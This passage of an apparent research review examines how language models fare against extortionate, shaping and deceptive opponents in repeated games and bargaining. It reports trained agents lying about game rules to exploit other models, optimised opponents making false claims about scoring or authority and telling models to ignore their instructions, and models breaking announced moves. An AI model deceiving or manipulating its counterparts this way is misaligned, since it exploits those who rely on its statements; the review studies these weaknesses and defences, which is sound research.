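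The announced end of the game doesn't justify this play. Against the strong extortioner, a model that knows there are 30 rounds would score highest by cooperating in the first 29 and defecting in the last.

Jung and colleagues tested whether it would help to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the best move for a single round may not lead to the highest total over the whole game. Qwen3's partner gap rose from 0.53 to 0.80, and its drop after exploitation stayed about the same, at 0.91. Llama changed little, with its gap going from −0.12 to −0.10 and its drop from −0.28 to −0.18.

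Their summary table makes the effect look larger than it was. It compares Qwen3's 0.80 with the average of 0.29 for all three reasoning models, but only Qwen3 received the reminder in this test. The proper comparison is with Qwen3's own 0.53 without the reminder. The table also makes Llama appear to get worse with the reminder, because it compares Llama alone with the average of Llama and Gemma.

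The reminder improved Qwen3's play only with generous programs. Its cooperation with them became high and steady, but its cooperation with the extortioners still collapsed within a few rounds. The reminder seems to have made Qwen3 a more consistent reciprocator. Its partner gap moved towards tit-for-tat's 0.89, and tit-for-tat also ends up in mutual defection with an extortioner. If the reminder had led Qwen3 to work out what maximised its score, it should have cooperated more with the extortioners too.

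### Comparing people and models

The German students had a partner gap of 0.34, almost the same as that of DeepSeek's model and between those of Qwen3 and Olmo. On this measure, the reasoning models as a group resemble people more than the instruction-tuned models do.

Students at Zhejiang University who knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds cooperated slightly more with the extortioner than with the generous program, a gap of −0.04. This gap lies between Llama's and Gemma's, but the students averaged about 1.65 points per round against the strong extortioner, compared with 1.3 for the German students. A player can have a gap near zero because it has learned that cooperation raises its score against both kinds of program, or because it ignores its opponent. Distinguishing the two requires each player's scores and the trend in its cooperation over the match.

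People and reasoning models may also withhold cooperation for different reasons. Many of the German students said they cared about equality, and some may have accepted a lower score to get it. In the examples that Jung and colleagues print, Qwen3 defected because it expected to earn more that way. Defecting for that reason differs from knowingly giving up points to refuse extortion, but the extortioner gets the same score either way.

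The instruction-tuned models may fail to retaliate because they tolerate unfair treatment or because they don't detect it. Hilbe and colleagues note that extortion is hard to detect because the unfairness appears only over many rounds. SODE's reputation test offers some support for the second explanation. When the prompt described a stranger's past behaviour and gave a reputation score, the instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 percentage points more often with high-reputation strangers than with low-reputation ones. But they barely adjusted to an opponent when they had only a list of moves.

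Other models readily punish unfairness when it is visible in a single number. In *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished unfair divisions of money more often than people did and were less sensitive to the cost. Their punishment rose sharply when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14. An extortioner that divided the proceeds openly in each round would probably provoke these models far more than one that spread the same unfairness over 30 rounds of cooperation and defection.

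*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In one group game, players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish one another. For models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, punishment received in one round had almost no correlation with punishment given in the next. Punishment is plainly visible in this game, so poor detection is a less likely explanation for the lack of retaliation. However, the script counted any reply it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, which may have hidden some retaliation.

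### Limits of the test

SODE can't show that training for reasoning caused the differences between the models. The five models come from different developers, differ in data and size, and include only two of one type and three of the other. Qwen3-8B can also answer without its reasoning phase, so running it both ways would have been a cleaner test. Jung and colleagues give no margins of error for the two measures, so small gaps such as Olmo's 0.02 and Gemma's 0.07 are hard to distinguish from each other or from zero.

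The test also provides little evidence about whether a model can learn to comply. The Zhejiang students' cooperation with the extortioner rose over hundreds of rounds, and only when they knew they were playing a computer program. The language models had 30 rounds, no memory of earlier matches and a prompt that called the opponent a "co-player". Adding one sentence to the prompt that describes the opponent as a fixed computer program would repeat the condition that mattered most for people.

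A random player that cooperates as often as the extortioner would also be a useful addition. A model that played the same way against both would not have detected that only the extortioner reacts to its moves.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of an extortionate program against that year's leading models. Neither Ye and colleagues nor *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* included an extortioner among the fixed opponents. Both also used ten-round matches, in which the strong extortioner's expected surplus could have been off by as much as 1.3 points per round. The evidence on extortion of the leading models therefore comes from how they treat other opponents, and from calculations that assume they would treat an extortioner the same way.

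## Training experiments: language models that learn from an exploitative opponent

A language model resembles Press and Dyson's evolutionary player much more during reinforcement learning than after deployment, when its weights no longer change. After each batch of games, training adjusts the weights to make moves followed by higher scores more likely, and the updated model plays the next batch. Researchers call the model a naive learner if its training treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment.

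The resemblance isn't exact. A training program works from noisy scores in short games, so Chen and Zinger's proof that an evolutionary player ends up cooperating fully doesn't strictly apply. Press and Dyson's extortioner also never changes, whereas the opponent in training may be learning too, and an opponent that learns can do worse things to a naive learner than extort it.

### Earlier opponent-shaping methods

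Opponent shaping means training one player to influence how another player learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a 2018 method, does this by calculating how a change in the player's strategy would affect the opponent's next update, which requires knowing the opponent's learning rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that LOLA's inventors were surprised when LOLA players settled on tit-for-tat, because ordinary learners had always ended up defecting.

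*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know the opponent's learning rule. Its method, M-FOS, treats a long series of games as a single game and trains the shaper to maximise its total score over the series, while the opponent updates its strategy between games. With payoffs of T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection.

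The learner scored less than the −2 it could have had by always defecting. A ZD extortioner can't cause this at these payoffs, because it holds the responder's surplus over −2 to a fixed positive fraction of its own. The two scores always add up to at least −4, so neither surplus can be negative.

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and work out a near-perfect reply. M-FOS then averaged −0.71, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under ZD extortion. If this opponent always cooperated, M-FOS's calculated surplus was about three times the opponent's. M-FOS therefore approximated extortion against this opponent, but it earned more against a slow learner by changing strategy before the learner could catch up.

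Shapers that exploit naive learners may still cooperate with each other. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained players that cooperated with naive learners early in a series of games and exploited them towards the end. When two players that had learned to extort naive learners trained against each other, both became cooperative. But shapers trained only with other shapers stayed in mutual defection, since none of them ever observed a naive learner responding to its moves.

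### Shaping a language model

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and answered with a single token. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, as usual, but defecting against a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5.

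Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The two players saw different information, and their weights changed at different times.

| | Learner | Shaper |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | The last round | The last round and a count of each outcome so far in the trial |
| Weights change | After each episode | After the whole trial |
| Training goal | Highest score in the episode | Highest total over the trial |
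| Learning rate in the main experiment | 0.00000141 | 0.000000141 |

The shaper never saw the learner's weights. It could notice the learner's updates only through their effect on the counts of outcomes.

After training, Garcia Segura and colleagues had each pair play 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives the average score per round, with a 95 per cent confidence interval over five training runs that differ only in their random seed.

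| Training condition | Shaper (or first learner) | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Two naive learners, one of which also sees counts | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Shaper against learner, main experiment | 3.96 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.04 |
| Learner that starts by cooperating about 75% of the time | 3.99 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Learner that starts at about 50% | 3.95 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
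| Learner that starts at about 25% | 3.98 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.07 |
| Payoffs presented in a table | 3.50 ± 0.16 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Moves listed in reverse order | 3.99 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |

Two naive learners drove each other into mutual defection. In the main experiment, judging by the scores, the shaper exploited the learner in about 97 per cent of rounds. Games of 50 and 100 rounds gave almost the same averages.

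Both players cooperated often at first. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing.

In the end, the shaper earned well above the cooperative payoff of 3, while the learner scored 0.10. But the learner was not complying then in Press and Dyson's sense, because it could have raised its score to 1 by always defecting. It may have complied during the middle stage, when the shaper still cooperated often enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

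One likely reason the learner didn't go back to defecting is that training uses only the moves a model tries. By the last stage the learner almost always cooperated, so its training included few examples of defection scoring higher. Similarly, when the researchers listed the moves in reverse order, both players began by cooperating about 99 per cent of the time, and in some runs neither changed until the researchers added a reward for more varied moves to the shaper's training.

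### How robust the result is

Garcia Segura and colleagues varied how cooperative the learner was at the start by changing only the letters that stood for the two moves. After mutual defection, untrained Gemma cooperated 68 per cent of the time when H stood for cooperation and K for defection, but only 24 per cent of the time with I and X. The shaper ended up with nearly everything in both cases, although it took longer to reduce its own cooperation when the learner started out less cooperative. How forgiving a model is before training may therefore be a poor predictor of how exploitable it will be afterwards.

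The narrow confidence intervals make the method look more dependable than it is. With the default training settings, results varied widely between seeds, and the researchers chose different settings for different opponents and prompts. An attacker who couldn't practice against a similar learner might do much worse.

The test with extra information rules out the simple explanation that a player wins because it has more information than its opponent. However, the better-informed player in that test received counts for the current episode only and kept the learner's training settings, so the test doesn't show whether the shaper's advantage came from maximising its score over the whole trial or from changing more slowly than its opponent. Changing more slowly can make a large difference, as it did for the slowly evolving hosts in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulation.

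Each shaper in ShapeLLM also faced only the learner it had trained with. Lu and colleagues reset both players' strategies at the start of every series, so M-FOS had to learn to shape a fresh opponent each time. ShapeLLM's players started from their initial weights only once, at the start of training. The ShapeLLM experiments therefore did not test whether a trained shaper could shape a new learner.

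### Is the shaper a ZD extortioner?

At ShapeLLM's payoffs, even an extortioner with a very large χ could average at most 3.67, because its responder would gain nothing by cooperating if it took more. The shaper's 3.96 is above this limit. When the prompt presented the payoffs in a table, the shaper's 3.50 was below the limit, but the learner's 0.53 was less than the minimum average of 1 point guaranteed to any responder to a ZD extortioner. The final scores therefore did not match those of a ZD extortioner in any of the experiments.

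An extortioner and the shaper both rely on an opponent that adapts to raise its own score. Both cooperate enough to keep that opponent cooperating, and both take the larger share. An extortioner has to keep cooperating in return, but the shaper almost stopped once the learner was in the habit of cooperating.

Garcia Segura and colleagues did not show that the shaper enforces any fixed relation between the scores. To test this, they could freeze the shaper, play it against many different opponents, and check whether the pairs of scores fall on a line. The shaper's moves can also depend on its counts of earlier outcomes, so its strategy need not be memory-one. Press and Dyson's relation holds against every opponent, while the evidence for the shaper comes from learners of one kind. A player that always defected against it would probably limit it to about 1 point.

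Shaping can also help the learner. In another experiment, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then averaged 5.88 and the learner 2.86, whereas two naive learners again got 1 each. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects.

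### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Two naive learners can hurt themselves without any shaper. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to maximise their own scores against copies of themselves. They used three games of ten rounds each:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma had the usual payoffs and called the moves A and B.
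- In Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both know all the values. The players propose at the same time how many of each item to keep. If they ask for more than there is, they share it in proportion to their requests.
- Trust-and-Split uses the same rule to divide ten coins, but the players hold secret rock-paper-scissors hands. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before proposing.

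In Trust-and-Split, both players do best over time by telling the truth and giving all ten coins to whoever values them more. Each then averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points in some rounds and 5 in others, for an average of 27.5.

All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly and then asked for every coin. Some had been fairly cooperative after their original training, but further training on their own scores made them greedy. Playing greedily would protect them against a constant defector, but it would also lose them the gains from cooperating with anyone.

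### How Advantage Alignment works

Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, which changes how much credit the training program gives each move. It uses the advantage, which is how much better a player does from a given round onwards than in comparable games. A move becomes more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Ordinary training uses only the player's own advantage. Writing A₁ for the player's advantage and A₂ for the opponent's, Advantage Alignment gives the move in round t a credit of

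A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) × A₁(k)]

The sum is positive if the player has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly, with recent rounds counting most. The second term therefore favours moves that help the opponent after good rounds and hurt it after bad ones. The number β sets the weight of this term, and with β = 0 the method is ordinary training.

The researchers used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that cooperating in the second round has an advantage of −0.5 for the player and +2 for the opponent. If the player's advantage in the first round was +1, the credit for cooperating is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9, or +0.31, and training makes cooperation more likely. If the player's first-round advantage was −1, the credit is −1.31 and training makes cooperation less likely.

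This pushes a model towards reciprocity without telling it to play tit-for-tat. Training requires information about the opponent's rewards, though the finished model doesn't. That information is easy to get when a model plays against itself but usually impossible to get when it plays against a competitor's model.

Each model trained against its current self in half of its games and against its earlier versions in the rest. Removing the earlier versions made the models greedy in Split No-Comm. Setting β to zero made them greedy in all three games, so training against varied versions of themselves wasn't enough to prevent greed.

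### Cooperators, defectors and the trained agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and with a constant cooperator. They cooperated with a constant defector only in the first round, and lost to it only because of that round. Over ten rounds, the agents' score would average 0.9 per round and the defector's 1.4.

The table gives average points per round in the other two games. The first score belongs to the first player named.

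| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent and its own copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Trained agent and cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Trained agent and defector | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

A defector scores slightly higher against a trained agent than against another defector, but far lower than trained agents score with each other. It therefore gains nothing by refusing to cooperate, which is what makes a partner strategy useful. A defector playing against an unconditional cooperator scores 141.7 points in Split No-Comm, well above the score from mutual cooperation.

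The training that protected the agents from exploitation didn't stop them from taking more than their share from unconditional cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator earned 49.9 with another cooperator but only 37.1 with a trained agent.

These results are averages over eight seeds of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight failed and became greedy. The average of 41.6 implies that the other six scored about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The method also failed on Olmo 3 7B with the settings chosen for Qwen. In all three runs, the model's output became malformed after about 400 training steps.

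Prompting untrained models to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other games. Copying an opponent's move is easy when there are only two possible moves, but harder when a player must first decide whether a proposal or a message counts as defection.

### Agents trained to exploit a fixed model

Piche and colleagues also froze one model and trained another to earn as much as possible from it. In Trust-and-Split, they trained Qwen-2.5-7B against GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit GPT-OSS, and the gap between their scores kept growing.

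Qwen did this partly by lying about the rules. For example, when Qwen had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock, Qwen would claim that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted such claims. In a sample exchange the researchers examined, it reasoned about the arithmetic and never considered that Qwen might be deceiving it. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced the same kind of exploitation after about 150 steps.

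An identical attack on the agents trained with Advantage Alignment failed. The attacker learned to cooperate instead, because that earned it more.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of model size than it seems, because the trained agents had practised Trust-and-Split for hundreds of steps and GPT-OSS had not. GPT-OSS also ran at low reasoning effort, which may have made it easier to fool. A fairer test would train GPT-OSS on the game with the same method, or at least let it reason for longer. Still, a model with perhaps a seventeenth as many parameters found a weakness in GPT-OSS by trial and error, without access to its weights.

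GPT-OSS wasn't an evolutionary player here, since it never learned. The attacker found and exploited a fixed weakness. The researchers also didn't test their agents against a ZD extortioner or a shaper. If the agents really play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner would end up in mutual defection with them. An attack on a model that is still being trained could be harder to withstand.

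### Extorting a player whose weights are fixed

A player trained to adapt during a match can also act somewhat like an evolutionary player without changing its weights. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small neural networks that weren't language models. They trained a network on 100-round games against random memory-one strategies until it could infer its opponent's strategy and move towards the best reply within the game. They then froze its weights and trained a second network against it.

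The second network learned to extort the first. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, it averaged about 0.9 points per round under one training method and about 1.25 under another. The two networks split the points unequally under both methods, but only the second method gave the extorting network more than the 1 point per round that mutual cooperation yields.

When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, as the shapers of Meulemans and colleagues had, but under the second training method some pairs later went back to defecting. Networks that trained from the start against a mixture of random strategies and other learning networks also learned to cooperate. When the researchers told these networks which kind of opponent they faced, they ended up defecting, apparently because they no longer needed to adapt during the game, so neither could extort the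 other.

A deployed model therefore differs from a model in training only in degree. Most of the small language models that faced ZD programs in SODE showed little sign of working out the best reply in 30 rounds. If a model were better at this, both it and a fixed extortioner would earn more. Weis and colleagues expect their findings to extend to large models because these also learn from the text they are given, but the networks they studied had a memory of only 128 numbers and were trained only on this game.

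### From small models to larger systems

Gemma-2-2B chose between two letters without writing out any reasoning, and in ShapeLLM the learner could see only one past round. A larger model that could see every past round might notice that its opponent had stopped cooperating, but it might also be better at shaping how an opponent learns. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open which effect would be stronger and how messages between the players would change the result.

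Longer games could help the learner by giving its training program a better estimate of what each move earns, but they could also help the shaper by giving it more rounds to exploit the learner before the next update.

An attacker also needs access to a victim that learns from their games. This is true even of M-FOS, which *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) treats as a security problem because it works without any knowledge of the victim's learning rule. ShapeLLM's learner trained only on games with its opponent, and its weights changed after every episode.

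A commercial model that learned from its interactions would combine data from many users in each update. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the effect of a single move on a learner shrinks in proportion to the number of games in the batch. Their shaper could make up for this because it played in every game in the batch. An attacker who played in one game in a million could not, unless the developer trained a separate copy of the model for each customer or let it learn mainly from a few partners.

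## Bargaining experiments: exploitation through messages and predictability

Press and Dyson's theorem is about moves, but a language model also reads its opponent's messages. An extortioner enforces a linear relation between the two players' scores, and messages can move the scores along that line but can't change it. If an extortioner with χ = 3 persuades a constant defector to always cooperate, the extortioner's average score rises from 1 to 3.73.

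Messages are a bigger threat to the limits on an opponent's gains. A partner strategy limits every opponent to 3 points per round, but only while the player follows it. For example, a constant defector averages 3 against Forgiver. That average would rise to 3.67 if the defector's messages persuaded the player to overlook half of the exploitations, and to 5 if the player overlooked all of them. The defector could do this without using a ZD strategy or enforcing a linear relation.

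Researchers tested this kind of exploitation in several experiments in 2026, though none of those described below included an extortioner.

### An opponent optimised only for profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, searched for the most profitable opponent against each of six models. The opponent was always GPT-5.2. A search program repeatedly varied the opponent's best instructions so far and kept the versions that earned it the most. The program had no list of known attacks, and its only feedback was the opponent's profit.

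The players could exchange messages for up to ten turns in each of four games:

- In ultimatum bargaining, they divide 100 points. If they agree, each pays a cost of 30.
- In the trade game, a buyer who values a day's use of a computer chip at 80 negotiates with a seller whose cost is 40. The optimised opponent is the buyer.
- In the joint project, each player secretly pledges money towards a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each. If the pledges fall short, both get their money back.
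- In the auction, each makes one sealed bid for an item worth 30 to either of them. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid.

A deal in any of the first three games creates 40 points of profit to share, and a player can always avoid a loss by refusing to deal or pledging nothing. If the opponent makes more than 40, the model must have lost points. The table shows the opponent's average profit before and after the search, over 20 matches each.

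| Model | Ultimatum | Trade | Joint project | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 | 12.2 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 | 14.5 → 20.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.9 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 | 6.8 → 24.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.3 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 | 9.2 → 27.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 → 42.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 | 4.5 → 27.4 |
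| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 → 39.1 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 | 7.6 → 16.8 |

In ultimatum bargaining, the opponent got close to an equal split before the search. Afterwards, it took 95 of the 100 points in every match against GPT-OSS, leaving GPT-OSS 25 points worse off than if it had refused. In the joint project, GPT-OSS contributed the entire 100 to a project worth 70 to it.

GPT-5.2 averaged −13.1 in ultimatum bargaining, according to Wang and colleagues, though it looks safe if judged only by its opponent's average of just under 40. The two averages add up to 26. They would add up to 40 if every match had ended in a deal, so only 13 of the 20 matches can have done so. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points on average in those 13.

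Wang and colleagues stress that the opponent relied mainly on ordinary hard bargaining, such as extreme opening demands, false deadlines and repeated questions about the lowest acceptable price. However, four of the six types of message they found in ultimatum bargaining were closer to fraud, because they made false claims about the rules, the scoring or the sender's authority. Some messages also told the model to ignore its instructions. False claims about the rules had also misled GPT-OSS in the experiment by Piche and colleagues.

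A ZD extortioner can't push the responder below what refusal pays, but these models often accepted less than that.

### A defence drawn from the worst matches

Wang and colleagues then gave each model the records of its most damaging matches and had it summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules. They added the rules to the model's prompt and ran it against the same opponent again. The table shows each model's own average in ultimatum bargaining.

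| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

The rules stopped the losses, but even the best result was less than half of the 20 points an equal split would bring. Average profits also became positive in the trade game and the joint project.

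The opponent in this test could not adapt to the rules. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most of the protected models also did well against newly optimised opponents, but a minority needed more rounds of the same treatment.

### Broken announcements in groups of five

A player who is deceived once might learn to ignore the deceiver. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. It then rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and its ratings went into its next planning prompt.

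The clearest results come from the diner's dilemma, a five-player prisoner's dilemma in which diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gets 3 points if all order cheaply and 2 if none do, but the expensive dish earns a diner 3.8 points more than the cheap one, whatever the others order.

The table gives average points per round. A player who was alone of its kind announced first.

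| Group | Smaller side's average | Larger side's average |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama 4 Maverick, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Two Llama, three Claude | 0.64 | 3.34 |
| Two Llama, three GPT | 4.38 | 1.53 |

Since everyone pays the same share, a diner who orders the expensive dish finishes each round exactly 5 points ahead of one who orders the cheap dish, so we can work out the players' orders from their scores. The lone Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31 per cent of rounds among GPT players and 52 per cent among Claude players, who almost always ordered the expensive dish. If Llama had done the same, it would have earned 2 points per round.

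The four GPT players each gained only 0.37 points over the 2 they earned among their own copies, and the four Claude players each gained only 0.62, so both groups still earned less than the cooperative payoff of 3. A lone GPT or Claude among four Llamas earned far more than 3.

It's less clear that the lies produced these gains. When all five players were GPT, they broke 97 per cent of their announcements but gained nothing from it, because everyone ordered the expensive dish. When Claude played with four Llamas and announced last, it was deceptive in only 15 per cent of rounds but still averaged 5.54. The Llamas seem to have kept ordering the cheap dish even though Claude mostly told them it would order the expensive one.

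Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Llama's trust ratings don't fit this explanation well. It gave GPT players an average rating of about 1.2 in the first five rounds, where 1 means that a player will definitely defect or lie. Despite this distrust, Llama still sometimes ordered the cheap dish, and the gap in scores lasted all ten rounds. Llama's trust in Claude players rose from 2.1 to 3.3 while it earned almost nothing. By then Claude was mostly honest about ordering the expensive dish, so the ratings appear to have tracked the other players' honesty rather than how well they treated Llama.

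The last row of the table reverses the pattern, and Shi and colleagues do not explain why. The scores imply that the three GPT players ordered cheaply in about 90 per cent of rounds, although they almost never did so with only one Llama in the group. Either the second Llama changed their behaviour completely or the figures contain an error.

A large gap in scores can also arise without exploitation. In another game, players who go to a bar gain 10 points if fewer than half of the players go and lose 5 otherwise, while those who stay home get nothing. When one Claude played with four Llamas, Claude averaged 8.55 points and the Llamas 0.04, because the Llamas nearly always stayed home. They did the same when they played only with one another, so Claude didn't gain at their expense.

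### Apologies after defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector could try to win back cooperation by apologising. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told two copies of a model how the previous round had gone and let each decide whether to apologise. Each then saw what the other had written and chose its next move. In the standard version, each player received a penalty of 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. When one player exploited the other, the exploiter received no penalty and the exploited player received 10.

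The table shows how often each player cooperated next when the exploiter had apologised.

| Model | Exploiter cooperated | Exploited player cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always acted in line with their apologies, but the exploited copy often retaliated anyway. Mistral's apologies were a poor guide to its next move. It even apologised after being exploited itself, and in all 30 such trials without information about earlier rounds, both copies then defected.

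These rates of forgiveness are far higher than in the game without messages that Pal and colleagues used, where four of five models never cooperated right after the opponent exploited them. The apologies may not be the reason, since the models, payoffs and prompts also differ. Only Claude allows a useful comparison within the experiment. The exploited copy cooperated 76 per cent of the time when the other copy apologised and 46 per cent when it did not. But Claude chose when to apologise, so the situations may have differed in other ways.

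If the models' forgiveness rates held over a long game, an opponent who defected and apologised every round could do well against some of them. With the standard penalties, its calculated average penalty would be 1.3 against Claude, 1.5 against GPT-5.5, 2.1 against Gemini and 3.7 against Mistral, compared with 2 for steady cooperation. Ufeoshi and colleagues didn't test such an opponent. Their models saw at most one earlier round, and a model that saw a long series of broken promises might stop forgiving.

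In a second experiment, a player who apologised could also offer to take over some of the other player's penalty points. After exploiting its copy, GPT-5.5 offered this in 29 of 30 trials and Gemini in 8, and both copies cooperated afterwards every time. Mistral offered it in all 30 trials, but the exploited copy cooperated in only one. Claude offered it in 14 trials, and 3 of them led to mutual cooperation, compared with 9 of the 16 trials in which it only apologised. The transfers changed only the penalties shown to the players before their last move, so they were a weak test of whether compensating for a defection restores trust.

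Some broken promises may have been misunderstandings. In a few of the printed exchanges, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection.

### What an opponent gains by predicting a model

A model can also lose points because its opponent knows what it will do. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) measured this with a version of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The table lists the prizes for each outcome as multiples of a base prize, with Row's prize first.

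| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half of the time whatever the value of k, because Column could exploit any uneven mix. Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

Foster tested six models with k set to 2, 4 and 8, and presented each decision in a new conversation. When k was 8 and the models could reason before answering, they chose Top as Row in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. Gemma 4 worked out the correct equilibrium in every sampled reply but then argued for a single move. When k was 2 and neither move was better, Gemma 4 chose whichever move the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies.

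A Column player who knows that Row will play Top can choose Right and win 2 every time, a third more than the equilibrium average of 1.5. Foster estimated such gains across all versions of the game by using half of a model's replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best move and the other half to see what that move would earn. He repeated this after giving the models a tool that returned a random number, which they could ignore.

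| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |

The gains are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision, but Gemma used it in only 7 per cent of decisions when k was 4 or 8.

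To make these gains, an opponent would need earlier examples of the model's play under the same prompt, because the order and labels of the options affected many of the model's choices. The opponent could collect these examples from any other copy of the model. Neither these gains nor the profits from deceptive messages involve an enforced relation between the players' scores.

### Could a language model be the extortioner?

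A ZD strategy requires choosing moves with particular probabilities, and the same experiments suggest that a model on its own would get them wrong. Foster also told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability and otherwise the other. When the two probabilities were unequal and the models could reason first, four of the six always chose the likelier letter, and the other two almost always did.

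A model that handled a ZD strategy in this way would turn each probability into 0 or 1. The strong extortioner from the German experiment, (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0), would become (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat and enforces equal payoffs. The other three programs in that experiment would also become tit-for-tat, so a model asked to forgive 8 per cent of exploitations would never forgive any. A model playing Press and Dyson's example, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), would never cooperate if it opened with defection.

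Showing the models their earlier choices changed the pattern but did not make it random. When the stated probability was 1/3, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences. Random choice at that probability would produce about 12 such sequences.

Filling quotas like this puts a player at a disadvantage in matching pennies, because an opponent can predict the next move, but it doesn't necessarily prevent extortion. The short proof depends only on how often the extortioner cooperates after each of the four outcomes. An extortioner who cooperated after exactly 11 of every 13 rounds of mutual cooperation, and kept similar quotas after the other outcomes, would still enforce the relation even if the responder could foresee every move.

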